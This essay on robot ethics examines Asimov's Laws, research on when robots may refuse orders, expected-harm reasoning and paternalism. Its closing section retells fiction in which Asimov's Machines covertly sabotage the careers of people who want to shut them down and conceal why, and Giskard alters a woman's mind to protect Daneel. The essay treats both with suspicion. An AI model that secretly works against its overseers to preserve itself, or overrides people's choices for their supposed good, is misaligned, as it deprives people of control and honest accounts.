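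George Ten nearly notices this. He points out that George Nine's brain has a criterion for telling a metal robot from a human of flesh. George Nine replies that an "urgent need to disregard shape and form" overrides it. Presumably the designers wanted to stop the robot from favouring people for their looks. But they did not restrict the instruction to comparisons between people, so it also made the robots disregard the difference between people and machines.

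Step 4 makes a separate mistake, which the Georges inherited from Harriman's design. It gives people who are fitter to give orders a stronger claim to protection. A four-year-old should not direct a surgical robot, but nobody would leave her in a burning building until the wiser adults were out. Without this step, the Georges could still have taken orders only from each other, but they would have had to protect everybody equally. The step takes protection away from malevolent people because of their character, contrary to Lanning's rule about skunks and angels, and also from people who are merely ignorant and have done nothing wrong. This goes further than a desert judgement, which at least depends on what a person did.

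The Georges also have poor evidence that they are the fittest. George Ten asks for a second opinion because he does not dare to judge the matter himself, but his adviser has a very similar brain and the same built-in criteria. Neither asks what task the fittest individual should be fit for, although an expert on positronic brains may be the wrong person to say how a patient likes to be lifted.

### Defining humans by species

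Clarke quotes a later novel in which robots adopt a simpler definition. They decide that human beings are "all members of the species, Homo sapiens", because robots with narrower definitions could cause immense destruction.

Defining humans by species would stop the Georges from counting themselves as human and ensure that children, fools and criminals count. But the burglar is human too, so the definition doesn't help the robot decide whether to obey his order to load his van. It also doesn't stop a robot from using Harriman's ranking of people by fitness to save the best ones first.

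The definition also has to cover borderline cases. In *The Bicentennial Man* (1976), a robot named Andrew Martin wants the law to recognise him as a man. His lawyers bring a case they intend to lose, arguing that a man with an artificial heart is no longer human, so nobody has to pay a debt to him. The World Court rules that a human body remains human no matter how many artificial parts it has. But the court bases humanity on having an organic brain, which Andrew lacks. The legislature accepts him as a man only after he arranges for his positronic brain to run down so that he will die.

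The surgeon who performs this operation is also a robot and may not damage a human being. Andrew removes this First Law obstacle by telling him, "I, too, am a robot." He then orders the surgeon to operate, and the surgeon obeys partly because Andrew looks so much like a man. The surgeon therefore obeys Andrew as he would a man, despite having accepted that Andrew is a robot he may damage.

Asimov treats this as a trick, but there is a good case for deliberately giving the two Laws different definitions, because a robot should protect a broad class of beings but can obey a much narrower one. If it is unsure whether a shape in the smoke is a person, it should attempt a rescue, since a mistake would usually do little harm. If it is unsure whether a voice on the telephone belongs to anyone entitled to give it orders, obeying could be disastrous.

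In *Robots and Empire*, the novel that introduced the Zeroth Law, the people of the planet Solaria also use a narrow definition of "human" for protection. According to Fandom's *R. Landaree*, an entry in a fan-written encyclopedia, they have abandoned the planet and left its robots under an overseer, Landaree. It recognises only people who speak with a Solarian accent as human. When a captain named D.G. Baley lands with Daneel, Landaree attacks both with a blaster and a neuronic whip, but it accepts their companion Gladia as human because she has the accent. Fandom's *Robots and Empire* adds that Baley considers the definition highly dangerous for the Solarians themselves, because robots might attack one whose accent slipped.

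Unlike the Georges, who arrived at their definition by judging people, Landaree has judged nobody. The Solarians decided in advance whose lives would count and chose a quick way to check, so Landaree doesn't need to think Baley wicked or stupid. Lanning's ban on judging who deserves death would not have saved Baley, since Landaree could obey it and still fire. Singer describes the same danger in one of Asimov's stories, where robots that recognise only one group as human carry out genocide while following the Laws, and compares it to ethnic cleansing.

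### Roles in place of rank

In 2009 Robin Murphy and David Woods, two American researchers who study how people and robots work together, proposed a replacement for the Second Law: "A robot must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles." Their robot might ignore a hacker. If someone gave an order beyond his authority, the robot might politely ask him to have a superior confirm it.

A person's role gives him authority over particular matters, and his role can change from place to place. A nurse may tell a hospital robot which patient to take to X-ray, but a Nobel laureate visiting his aunt there may not. In the laureate's own kitchen, he gives the orders and the nurse is a guest. This doesn't make either of them inferior. A burglar cannot order a household robot to load the silver because he has no role in the household, and an honest stranger couldn't either, for the same reason.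 A householder convicted of fraud can still order his own robot to make tea.

But people can assign roles unfairly. *Verbal Programming of Robot Behavior* (2019) describes a small robot that takes spoken instructions. In one example, someone tells it to complain instead of doing what Rick says. The robot still moves when other people ask it to, but when Rick asks, it answers, "I don't take orders from you." The robot has no opinion of Rick's character, and the person who gave the instruction may have had a very low opinion of him or may just have been annoyed.

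Rick's case also shows that a person with no right to give a robot orders can still give it useful information. Suppose he shouts, "Stop, there's a child behind you!" If the robot ignores this as an order from someone without authority, it may hit the child. It should look behind itself no matter who shouts the warning.

### Testing an order

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, included authority in a longer series of tests. Before a robot accepts an order to do something, it should consider five questions:

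- **Knowledge:** does it know how?
- **Capacity:** is it physically able to?
- **Priority and timing:** can it do it right now?
- **Social role:** does its relationship to the speaker oblige it to?
- **Permissibility:** would doing it violate a moral or social rule?

Their software expresses the last two questions in formal logic. If *O* means that the robot is obliged to do something and *R* means that it is permitted to refrain, the robot adopts the goal when *O* is true and *R* is false. A supervisor can oblige it to do ordinary things, but only an administrator can oblige it to adopt certain goals. In the demonstration, the robot is permitted to refrain only if the action might harm someone, including the robot itself.

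Briggs and Scheutz tried this on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, which stood facing an edge. A person with authority over it told it to walk forward:

| Test | Result for "Walk forward" |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | It has a routine for moving one metre |
| Capacity | Its legs work: it has just sat down and stood up when told to |
| Priority and timing | Nothing else is keeping it busy |
| Social role | The speaker may give it ordinary orders, so it is obliged to walk |
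| Permissibility | Its sonar finds no support ahead, so walking might harm it and it may refuse |

The first time, the robot starts the routine, its sonar detects the drop, and it replies that it cannot walk forward because there is no support ahead. When the person repeats the order, the robot already has this information, so it refuses without starting the routine, saying, "But, it is unsafe." The person then says, "I will catch you," which counts as an exception to the rule that walking off an edge may cause harm. The robot is no longer permitted to refrain, and it walks at the next command.

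IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* points out that the robot reverses Asimov's Second and Third Laws by putting its own safety ahead of an order. Under Asimov's ranking, it would have had to walk off the edge the first time it was ordered to.

The robot could refuse the same order from a stranger because he was not its supervisor, without judging whether he was clever or kind. But the reliability of a promise to catch it depends on who makes the promise. The robot believes the speaker, so a bully could make the same promise and then step back. To protect itself, the robot would have to estimate whether this person keeps his word, just as the robot waiter had to decide whom to believe about a drink. This is a limited judgement about the person, and whether he caught the robot last time is better evidence for it than whether he is faithful to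 his wife.

Briggs and Scheutz call their demonstrations proofs of concept, and their robot's only principle for refusing an order concerns safety. Suppose the robot's owner tells it to fetch a bicycle from the neighbour's garden. He has authority over the robot and nobody will get hurt, so the robot would obey. To refuse, it needs a rule against taking other people's property. Applying that rule requires judging that something is wrong, but the judgement can be about the robot's own action. The owner may honestly believe that the bicycle is his, and the robot can decline to take it until someone has settled who owns it, without concluding that he is a thief.

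### Refusals that a person can overrule

In later work, Briggs, Williams and colleagues, in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, call it critical that robots be able to reject commands that might break moral rules and hurt people. But robots also make mistakes, so someone may need to overrule a refusal. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a robot must give reasons when it refuses, and that the reason should determine whether the user can insist:

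| The robot refuses because | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| It cannot do the task | No |
| The task endangers the user | Yes |
| The task endangers other people or the surroundings | No |
| The task would damage the robot | In an emergency |
| The task is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| The task is inefficient | In an emergency |

The user can accept a danger to himself, but not on behalf of a worker standing nearby. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) imagines a care home where a resident, Mohammed, asks a robot to fetch his bag, and the robot infers that he wants to smoke. It compares the request with its standing objectives, such as keeping him safe, and tries to resolve any conflict by talking to him. Refusing might protect his health, but it might also worsen his depression. It would also be paternalism, which means overriding a person's choice for his own good.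 Under the scheme that Slavkovik and colleagues propose, Mohammed could insist if he was risking only his own health, but not if the resident in the next chair was breathing from an oxygen cylinder. The robot does not need to judge whether smokers deserve what happens to them in either case.

The robot in the care home can also answer residents differently depending on what it has stored about them. That seems reasonable if it has recorded that a resident has asthma, but much less so if it has recorded that he was rude to the staff.

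The entry for unethical and illegal tasks is harder to defend. Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of an assistant robot that refuses to send phishing emails because it would be immoral. They regard machines as tools that extend a person's will, so they would let the user insist, provided he understands that he is breaking a norm and accepts liability. They also expect him to argue the point with the robot first. But the recipients have not consented to being defrauded, just as the worker has not consented to being hit by a robot arm. A fraudster who doesn't expect to get caught also has little reason to refuse liability.

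Another of their examples shows why they want some way to override the rules. A passenger forces a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn because he needs to get to hospital. If the road is empty, it would be absurd for the taxi to refuse. The better rule is probably to let the user insist on breaking a norm only when the likely harm falls on him or is trivial for everyone else. The robot could apply that rule by estimating who would be harmed, without having to decide whether the user is honest.

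A robot can sometimes avoid arguing over an order by offering another way to do the job. In a scenario from *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robot refusals, a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot can obey, say that it is worried about hurting someone, or offer to bring a dolly. The dolly would get the crate moved without the robot commenting on the supervisor's judgement. Participants rate each response on appropriateness, trust and other measures, including who is to blame if something goes wrong.

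No such compromise is possible when the person wants control of the machine itself. Slavkovik and colleagues suggest that a driverless car might refuse to let a human drive at night if too many accidents have happened when a human took over in the dark. The car does not have to blame anyone, since poor eyesight would justify the refusal as well as recklessness would. But it has to decide whose accidents to count. Counting everybody's would keep a careful driver from driving because of other people's crashes, while counting only his would require the car to keep a record of his past conduct and use it against him.

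## Preventing harm that has not happened yet

A car that won't let someone drive at night because of past crashes is meant to prevent an accident that may never happen. Asimov's inaction clause seems to require the same foresight, because it doesn't limit how far ahead a robot must look or how likely the harm must be. The danger in the knife and burning house cases was obvious and seconds away. But a robot might learn in January that a man has a small chance of attacking his brother in June, and the clause as written covers that too.

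### How likely and how soon

A robot waiter can't refuse to serve every drink it hasn't tested, but it also can't wait until it is certain a drink is poisoned before it acts. The inaction clause creates the same problem for every kind of harm. Clarke notes that Asimov's robots often cannot act at all without some risk to a human, so a useful robot has to judge how much risk is tolerable. The Laws give no guidance on this, or on how to weigh a likely minor injury to one person against an unlikely serious injury to another. Clarke finds the stories inconsistent on the second question. In one novel, a robot claims that the First Law deals with "specific individuals and certainties". Clarke calls this poetic licence, because harm to individuals also involves probabilities.

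*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which derives rules for robots from science fiction, includes an automatically amended rule that addresses part of the problem. Under this rule, a robot sets its priorities by the "severity and immediacy" of the potential harm, so it would deal with a fire before a loose stair carpet. But the rule only ranks dangers, so the robot would turn to the carpet once the fire was out, and then to the next danger. The rule also doesn't mention probability.

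A simple rule from decision theory supplies the missing threshold. The robot should intervene when

*p* × *H* > *C*

- ***p*** is the probability that the harm will happen if the robot does nothing. If the intervention might not work, *p* should be the amount by which it lowers that probability.
- ***H*** is how bad the harm would be.
- ***C*** is the cost of intervening, in the same units as *H*. It includes any injury the robot causes, the freedom and time that people lose, and the risk of making things worse.

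If a death counts as 1,000 units of harm, a toddler at the edge of a pond who has a 2% chance of drowning faces an expected harm of 20. Taking her hand does perhaps 0.1 units of harm, so the robot should take it. A man eating peanuts who has a one-in-a-million chance of choking to death faces an expected harm of 0.001. Annoying him by taking the bowl away would do more harm than that, so the robot should leave him alone.

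The time left before a harm affects the result, even though it isn't in the formula. Harm that is months away is usually harder to predict, and the robot will have other chances to prevent it. Suppose a man buys a kitchen knife on Monday, quarrels with his brother on Tuesday and walks to his brother's house with the knife on Wednesday. On Monday, nothing distinguishes him from other people who buy kitchen knives. If the robot waits, it may get much better evidence, or the man may go home. But if it waits too long, it may have to break his arm to stop him, or arrive after the stabbing. The robot therefore has to compare acting now with acting later, as well as with doing nothing.

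### Ten thousand people under restraint

When applied to a whole population, the expected-harm rule can justify restraining thousands of people who would never have hurt anybody, even though it looks sensible for one toddler and one pond.

In this invented example, 100 people in a population of 1,000,000 will commit a serious assault. A predictor catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

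| | Will commit an assault | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Although the predictor is right about 99% of attackers and 99% of everyone else, fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flags are dangerous. The rest of the population is so large that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the attackers.

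An assault does 200 units of harm and restraining someone does 1. For each flagged person, *p* is 99/10,098, or about 0.98%, so the expected harm is about 1.96 units. That is more than the harm of restraint, so the robot restrains all 10,098 people, doing 10,098 units of harm to prevent 19,800.

The robot restrains these people without finding them guilty or forming an opinion of their characters, and it would restrain a sleepwalker with the same score. It need not believe that any particular one of them will attack, since it puts the chance at about 1%. It complies with Lanning's ban on judging who deserves death, but it still takes away the freedom of 9,999 harmless people. If one of them protests that he has done nothing, the robot can agree and still hold him. His innocence matters only if it changes the prediction, and the robot has already used his record to make that prediction.

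Lanning's ban stops a robot from treating guilty people worse than innocent ones, but it also means the robot cannot give innocent people more protection. A court can imprison someone as a punishment only after finding them guilty, which protects everyone it has not found guilty. A robot that never considers guilt cannot offer that protection.

The result also depends on the numbers. If an assault did 100 units of harm, the expected harm per person would be 0.98 and the robot would let everybody go. It would also let them go if it weighted harm it does more than 1.96 times as heavily as harm it allows. Neither change would guarantee anyone's freedom, because a better predictor could reverse the result.

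The robot's reasoning fails partly because it compares restraint only with doing nothing. Robots might instead follow each flagged person at a distance and step in only if he starts an attack. If they stop 90 of the 99 attacks, they prevent 18,000 units of harm. If being followed does each person 0.05 units of harm, following everyone does about 505 units, and restraining the 90 attackers does another 90. The net benefit is about 17,400 units, compared with 9,702 for restraining everyone at the start. Nine more people suffer an assault, but nobody loses his freedom before he has done something threatening.

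As interventions become less harmful, though, the robot has a reason to use them on more people. The chance that a random person will commit an assault is 0.01%, which gives an expected harm of 0.02 per person. If less intrusive surveillance harms each person by only 0.01 and would let the robot prevent every attack, the rule justifies watching all 1,000,000 people.

### Requiring prior wrongdoing

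A designer could forbid the robot to restrain anyone who has not already done something wrong. Suppose 540 of the flagged people have a conviction for violence and 40 of them will commit an assault. The other 9,558 have no conviction, and 59 of them will commit an assault.

| Flagged people | Number | Future attackers | Expected harm per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a conviction | 540 | 40 | 14.8 |
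| Without a conviction | 9,558 | 59 | 1.23 |

The expected-harm rule would still restrain both groups, since both figures are above 1. If the robot has to find prior wrongdoing, it releases the 9,558, which spares them one unit of harm each but allows 59 more assaults, which cause 11,800 units in total. The requirement therefore increases total harm by 2,242 units, so it cannot be justified by counting harm.

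The argument for it is that people should be able to keep their freedom by behaving well. Someone who knows that the robot will restrain him only if he attacks somebody can avoid restraint by choosing not to attack. Someone flagged for his age, address and sleeping habits has no such choice, and the robot treats him as if he had already decided to attack. The victims can reply that they have done nothing wrong either, and that 59 of them will be assaulted so that other people can avoid a much smaller harm.

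Restraining innocent people isn't always unjust. We may quarantine a traveller with a dangerous infection, for example, without blaming him for it. But the traveller can infect people even if he means no harm, whereas a flagged man can still choose not to hit anyone. The case for restraining the flagged man is therefore weaker, though it would be hard to argue that no level of danger could justify it. If there were a 90% chance that he would commit a massacre, most people would probably want the robot to act before he had broken any law.

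A rule that requires a past conviction would still have the robot restrain 540 people, of whom 500 are not going to attack anyone and many have presumably already served their sentences. A fairer rule would require a present threat, such as a raised fist or an attempt to break down a door. Either rule requires a wrongness judgement, by the robot or a court, before the robot may act on its prediction. Either would also need an exception for blameless threats, or the robot could not stop the madman with the torch.

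### Taking the clause out

A company could avoid all of this by deleting the inaction clause. Asimov tried that in *Little Lost Robot* (1947), in which researchers on an asteroid work for short periods in gamma radiation. The radiation doesn't harm them if they leave in time, but it quickly destroys a positronic brain. Because a researcher might forget to leave, the station's robots keep rushing in to rescue them and wrecking themselves. The risk is real, and the clause has no exception for unlikely harm.

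The company therefore supplies some robots whose First Law only forbids them to harm a human being. When a researcher loses his temper and tells one of them to get lost, it hides among 62 physically identical robots with the full Law, and Susan Calvin has to find it.

She explains why the shortened Law is dangerous. A modified robot could hold a heavy weight over a man and let go, knowing that it was quick and strong enough to catch the weight before it hit him. Letting go would not count as harming him, because the robot could still prevent the injury. Once the weight was falling, however, gravity would cause the injury, and the shortened Law would not require the robot to prevent it, so the robot could kill the man without breaking the Law.

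A narrower fix would require robots to prevent harm from any danger they created. The robot would then have to catch the weight, but it could still watch a man drown if it hadn't pushed him in, which is the morality Clough mocked.

Keeping the clause and adding the expected-harm rule would be better. If a worker has a one-in-10,000 chance of staying too long and the exposure would do him 500 units of harm, the expected harm is 0.05 units. Dragging him out at once would ruin his experiment and destroy an expensive robot, which is surely a greater harm. Calling him over a loudspeaker when his time is nearly up would do almost no harm.

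Calvin's final test illustrates why *p* should measure what the robot can change. She puts herself in apparent danger after making sure the robots understand that any gamma rays in their path would destroy them before they could reach her. The ordinary robots stay where they are. As Clarke explains, a robot that knows it cannot prevent harm has no First Law reason to sacrifice itself trying. An attempt that cannot reduce Calvin's danger has an expected benefit of zero, however great that danger is. The missing robot reveals itself by moving, because its training on the station lets it recognise the rays as harmless infrared.

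### Keeping it without limit

A few months later, the same magazine published *With Folded Hands* (1947) by the American writer Jack Williamson. The story shows the opposite danger. Its robots, called humanoids, have a directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They arrive in a small town and take over the housework, then the driving and anything that involves a sharp tool, until people have nothing left to do. The humanoids operate on the brains of those who remain unhappy. The story ends with the main character insisting that he is happy, his hands folded because he has nothing else to do with them.

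In the formula, the humanoids set *C* at zero when an intervention takes away only a person's freedom. Any *p* above zero is then enough for them to intervene. They take away a man's saw, for example, because he could cut himself with it. They treat everyone this way, so they don't need to judge anyone careless or wicked.

Counting unhappiness as a harm would not prevent the mistake, because the robots already count it, and that is why they operate. Once a patient is content, there is no unhappiness left to count. To object to the surgery, we have to say that people lose something when they lose control over their own lives, even if they no longer mind. A robot that measures only injuries and feelings does not count that loss.

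Asimov's robots can be paternalistic on a smaller scale. Clarke describes one that keeps the human crew out of the control room for safety's sake because it believes, perhaps correctly, that it can hold an energy beam steadier than they can. Clarke also quotes Elijah Baley's cynical version of the First Law, in which a robot must not hurt people unless it can prove the hurt is for their ultimate good.

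Care robots raise the same problem in ordinary homes. A common objection to protective machines is that old people are entitled to choose their own risks. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues list free will, privacy and dignity alongside safety as things that matter for robots in homes and health care.

Suppose a woman of 84 wants to walk to a friend's house on an icy morning. Her chance of a bad fall is 2%, and a fall would do her 100 units of harm, so the expected harm is 2 units. Whether a robot lets her go depends on how much it decides the visit is worth. If it considers only her physical safety, it gives the visit no value and locks the door. If it counts the lost visit as 5 units of harm, it lets her go, but it will lock the door if a harder frost raises the risk to 6% and the expected harm to 6 units.

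The robot could estimate how much she values the visit. That would be better, but she would still need the robot's agreement to leave her own house. Alternatively, the robot could let her decide. It would tell her about the ice, offer her an arm or a lift, and open the door if she still wanted to walk. This seems right if she understands the danger, since, like the smoker in the care home, she is risking only herself. Some people will get hurt, but we already accept injuries among younger people who ski.

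The robot still has to find out whether she understands. If she hasn't noticed the ice, a warning is enough. If she has dementia and thinks it is July, her insistence carries much less weight, and the robot may have to delay her while it calls someone. It is then judging her capacity to make this decision, which is a judgement about a person but doesn't involve blame. If she is competent, she is entitled to go, even if going is foolish.

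### A robot that looked ten seconds ahead

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a robot that predicts harm to others and acts to prevent it. In their starting example, a robot and a human are both heading for a hole. The robot simulates each of its possible actions and scores the danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with 4 for a low-speed collision:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
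|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Only the human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Only the human falls in |

If every action would leave the human equally safe, the robot chooses one that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here it moves ahead and to the right, and bumps into her. Winfield and colleagues observe that this matches the First Law remarkably well, since the robot normally avoids collisions with people but will risk one to prevent something worse. They don't claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

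The experiments used e-pucks, small, simple mobile robots. Robot A, named after Asimov, had the prediction system. Robot H stood in for the human and could not detect the hole, a virtual square 60 centimetres across. A tracking system supplied the robots' positions, and a laptop ran the simulations.

Asimov's clause sets no limit on how far ahead a robot must look for harm, so the engineers had to choose one that A's computing power allowed. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time and A updated its predictions every half second, so it could simulate about 300 seconds of activity between updates. The engineers chose to look 10 seconds ahead, which left time to test about 30 actions. Looking a minute ahead would have left time for only five.

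In the first trial, A was alone and avoided the hole in every run. In the second, H headed straight for the hole. A rescued H every time by leaving its route and moving into H's path, which triggered H's obstacle avoidance and turned H away. A then continued to its own goal.

The third trial added another stand-in, H2, so that two "humans" approached the hole at once. Over 33 runs, A rescued at least one of them about 58% of the time and both 9% of the time. Winfield's (2014) blog post, also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gives the counts: one rescued in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. He writes that there was clearly time to save one and attributes the 14 failures to dithering. A would start towards one robot, notice the other, change course and reach neither in time. The successes depended on small differences between runs, which sometimes let A detect one robot's danger first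 and commit to rescuing it before noticing the other's.

This is close to what happened to Speedy on Mercury, except that here the robot faced two equal, competing claims under the same Law. Clarke quotes a later Asimov novel in which a robot facing two equally bad options picks one unpredictably and sticks to it. Winfield and colleagues could have added such a rule, but left it out because they thought the choice should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. That caution makes sense if one person is a child, or has pushed the other towards the hole. But when the two people are alike, it is hard to see an ethical objection to tossing a coin, since the robot would otherwise often save nobody.

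Robot A predicted harm without judging conduct. It could not determine whether H was careless, desperate or sleepwalking, and would have intercepted H in any case. It also assumed that H would continue in a straight line at the same speed, so in effect it treated each predicted fall as certain. It would therefore also have blocked a human who meant to stop at the edge and look in. The method worked because H automatically turned away from obstacles, whereas a determined person could have stepped around A.

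According to Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, a robot with this kind of design can attend to "one kind of moral consideration" if consequences matter at all in morality. This is a much weaker claim than saying that it can choose the right action overall.

### What later robots added

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the decision system so that they could check it with formal logic. They proved that it would choose an action predicted to leave a human in the hole only if every other action was predicted to do the same. The proof shows that the robot follows its priorities, but it can't guarantee a rescue. In their simplified version of the two-human experiment, one human never fell in and the other fell in about 72% of the time, usually because the hole lay between her and the robot.

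Dennis and colleagues also acknowledge that their system treats an outcome as equally bad whatever the circumstances. A fall counts the same whether the person who fell chose the risk or someone else pushed her into it. They expect this to be too simple for robots in the home, especially where privacy conflicts with reporting.

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) switched to two Nao robots, one standing in for a human, and added orders to the experiment. The stand-in ordered the other robot to go to one place, then walked towards a dangerous one itself. The other robot disobeyed at first, blocked the stand-in's path until it stopped, and then carried out the order.

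Their robot scores the human's predicted safety on a scale from 0 to 1, using the distance *d* in metres between the danger and the place where the human is expected to end up:

safety = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(*d* − 0.25)</sup>)

If the score is above 0.75, the robot takes its orders and its own safety into account. At 0.75 or below, it considers only the human's safety. The cut-off is about 36 centimetres from the danger. Vanderelst and Winfield say they chose the numbers in the safety formula arbitrarily and that other values give similar behaviour. The cut-off would matter a great deal to a real person, because below it the robot would disregard her wishes. Once she was heading for the danger, it would presumably ignore an order to stand aside, however well she understood the risk.

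The robot also switches plans only when the best option beats the next best by at least 0.2, so that small measurement errors don't make it switch repeatedly. This might reduce dithering, but the four experiments had only one "human", so they did not repeat the dilemma.

Bremner and colleagues repeated these experiments with a new decision system. Their robot treats two plans as equally safe for the human if both keep her more than 1.5 metres from the danger. It can then choose between them on other grounds instead of pursuing ever smaller reductions in risk, which gives it the tolerance that Williamson's humanoids lacked. The robot also assumes that the human doesn't know which places are dangerous, which makes blocking her easier to justify because she hasn't chosen the risk. In a real home she would often know, and if she didn't, the robot could usually just tell her.

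All these robots knew in advance where the danger was. Recognising danger in an unfamiliar scene is harder. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose AI models on scenarios drawn from hospital injury reports. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the proposed response is to tell her immediately. Three leading models identified the likely type of injury from written descriptions about 92% of the time on average. They did worse at predicting how an action would change the danger, with a top score of 74%. A robot following the expected-harm rule must predict both, because it could recognise that the child is in danger and still misjudge what will help.

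Jindal and colleagues also showed the models short generated videos and asked for the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, was off by 0.75 seconds on average and came within half a second of the human raters' answer in 56% of the videos. A robot that could find this moment reliably would have less reason to restrain people early, because it could give them until then to stop.

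In a different test a year later, *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026) reports results for a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in 60 cases with a physical robot. In the 20 cases that called for a warning, the model's timing was off by about four seconds on average. Whether that matters depends on what the robot does. In one recorded example, a person slumps back onto a sofa, and the robot comes over and stays nearby. Arriving four seconds early, or when the person is only tired, would do little harm. But a robot that grabbed a man's wrist four seconds early might restrain someone who was about to put the knife down.

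## Judging what harms humanity: the Zeroth Law

A robot that grabs a man's wrist too early misjudges one man, and other people can find out that he meant no harm. The Zeroth Law requires a robot to predict what will harm humanity as a whole, which is much harder to check. Asimov wrote about machines acting on such predictions in 1950, thirty-five years before he named the rule.

### Deliberate mistakes

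*The Evitable Conflict* (1950), the last story in *I, Robot*, takes place in a world whose economy depends on the advice of huge computers called the Machines. Stephen Byerley, the former district attorney, now heads the world government. Small things have started to go wrong. A steel company has overproduced, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and the mercury mines at Almaden are producing less than they should. Byerley finds that people involved in these failures belong to the Society for Humanity, a small group of powerful men who resent taking instructions from a machine. He concludes that they are disobeying the Machines to discredit them. He plans to outlaw the Society, dismiss its members from every responsible post, and make future applicants swear that they don't belong to it.

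Susan Calvin tells him that the Machines are behind the trouble. A Machine treats an executive's disobedience as data and adjusts its advice to allow for it. To use invented figures, suppose a steel director always makes 10% less than the Machine recommends. If the world needs 100 tonnes, the Machine can recommend 111 and get almost the right amount. But it could also recommend 130, and he would make 117 tonnes and be unable to sell 17 of them. Calvin believes the Machines are using this kind of knowledge to damage the careers of Society members.

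She reasons that the Machines work for all humanity, so their First Law must forbid them to harm humanity. Economic disruption harms humanity, and losing the Machines would cause more disruption than anything else. The Machines therefore protect themselves first, by removing the people who want to get rid of them. Vrasayana loses his factory and gets another job. Villafranca, the canal engineer, no longer runs an important project. The company that ran the mercury mines loses control of them.

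Clarke describes the Machines' errors as "artificial stupidity", intended to make people think that machines are fallible and that humans still have a role. Calvin, however, thinks the errors are aimed at particular people.

The Machines treat these people as dangerous rather than guilty. Calvin says that Vrasayana can do no harm in his new job, which matters for prevention but would be irrelevant if the aim were to punish him. Byerley, by contrast, regards the members as culprits and blames them for trouble that, on Calvin's account, the Machines caused. A robot that made wrongness judgements might have objected to letting people take the blame for something they hadn't done, but the Machines did not.

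The Society may also be right that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Byerley draws the same conclusion after hearing Calvin's theory. Calvin replies that mankind never had a say, because it was always at the mercy of the climate, economic forces and war. Her reply is weak because nobody decides that there will be a drought, whereas a Machine decided that Vrasayana should lose his factory, and he could have argued with it if he had known.

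He never gets the chance. When Byerley asked about the errors, the Machine answered that the matter "admits of no explanation". Calvin takes this to mean that the truth would make people unhappy, so the Machine must not reveal it. Her theory is hard to test, because if the economy runs well, the Machines are working, and if it runs badly, they intended it to. She even suggests that they may be leading humanity towards a farming society with fewer people, or a rigid caste system, because only they know what is best. If so, hardly anything could count as evidence that a Machine had made a mistake.

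Calvin does mention one limit, which is that a Machine may not harm anyone more than minimally. As the SF Encyclopedia puts it, the Machines break the First Law only for "very small values" of harm. This is hard to reconcile with the caste system, which would presumably do more than minimal harm to those at the bottom. Still, the limit means that the Machines may take a man's factory but not his life, however much humanity would gain from his death. The Zeroth Law, as Asimov worded it in 1985, contains no such limit.

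### Baley's version and its translation

Near the climax of *The Caves of Steel*, Elijah Baley gives a cynical version of the First Law, in which a robot may hurt people if it can prove that this is for their ultimate good. In his 1956 French translation, Jacques Brécard changed the condition so that the robot has to prove that the harm would benefit humanity in general. His change put the idea of the Zeroth Law into one of Asimov's novels almost thirty years before Asimov stated it.

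The change makes a large difference. Baley's version permits a robot to break a man's leg to keep him off a plane that is going to crash, because he is better off with a broken leg than dead. Brécard's version also permits a robot to break a man's leg to stop him from casting the deciding vote for a war that will be fought far from his home, although the man gains nothing.

A robot that breaks a man's leg to save him from a crash is being paternalistic, but one that breaks his leg to prevent a war is sacrificing him for other people. If the robot says it is acting for his own good, the man can reply that he is no better off, and he is well placed to know. That reply doesn't work against a robot that says it is acting for humanity, because his own condition doesn't show whether humanity is better off.

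Baley is being sarcastic about proof, since he suspects that a clever enough robot could prove anything. Even so, both versions are stricter than the Zeroth Law, which doesn't require the robot to prove anything before it acts.

### What Giskard did

In *Robots and Empire* (1985), set more than 150 years after Baley's death, Daneel works with Giskard, a robot that can read people's emotions and alter their minds. They realise that a robot's designers can change what the First Law covers by redefining "human being", as the Solarians did with their accent test. Clarke recounts that one robot begins to suggest that if humans can modify the Laws, robots might be able to as well, but he can't finish the sentence because his brain nearly seizes up. The inference is poor in any case, since a parliament's power to change the speed limit doesn't entitle drivers to change it.

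Daneel also remembers that the dying Baley, to comfort him, compared a human life to one thread in a tapestry and told him to keep his mind on the tapestry. Baley was talking about his own death, which he had accepted, and telling someone else that his life is only a thread is quite different.

Daneel states the Zeroth Law during a confrontation with Vasilia, the roboticist whose changes to Giskard's brain made him telepathic. According to Fandom's article on the novel, she wants Giskard back and threatens to destroy Daneel. Giskard finds the new law too abstract to accept fully, but he accepts it enough to stop her and erase her memory of his powers. Like the Machines, the robots therefore begin by protecting themselves for humanity's sake. Anyone who reasons this way deserves some suspicion, although Giskard turns out to be needed.

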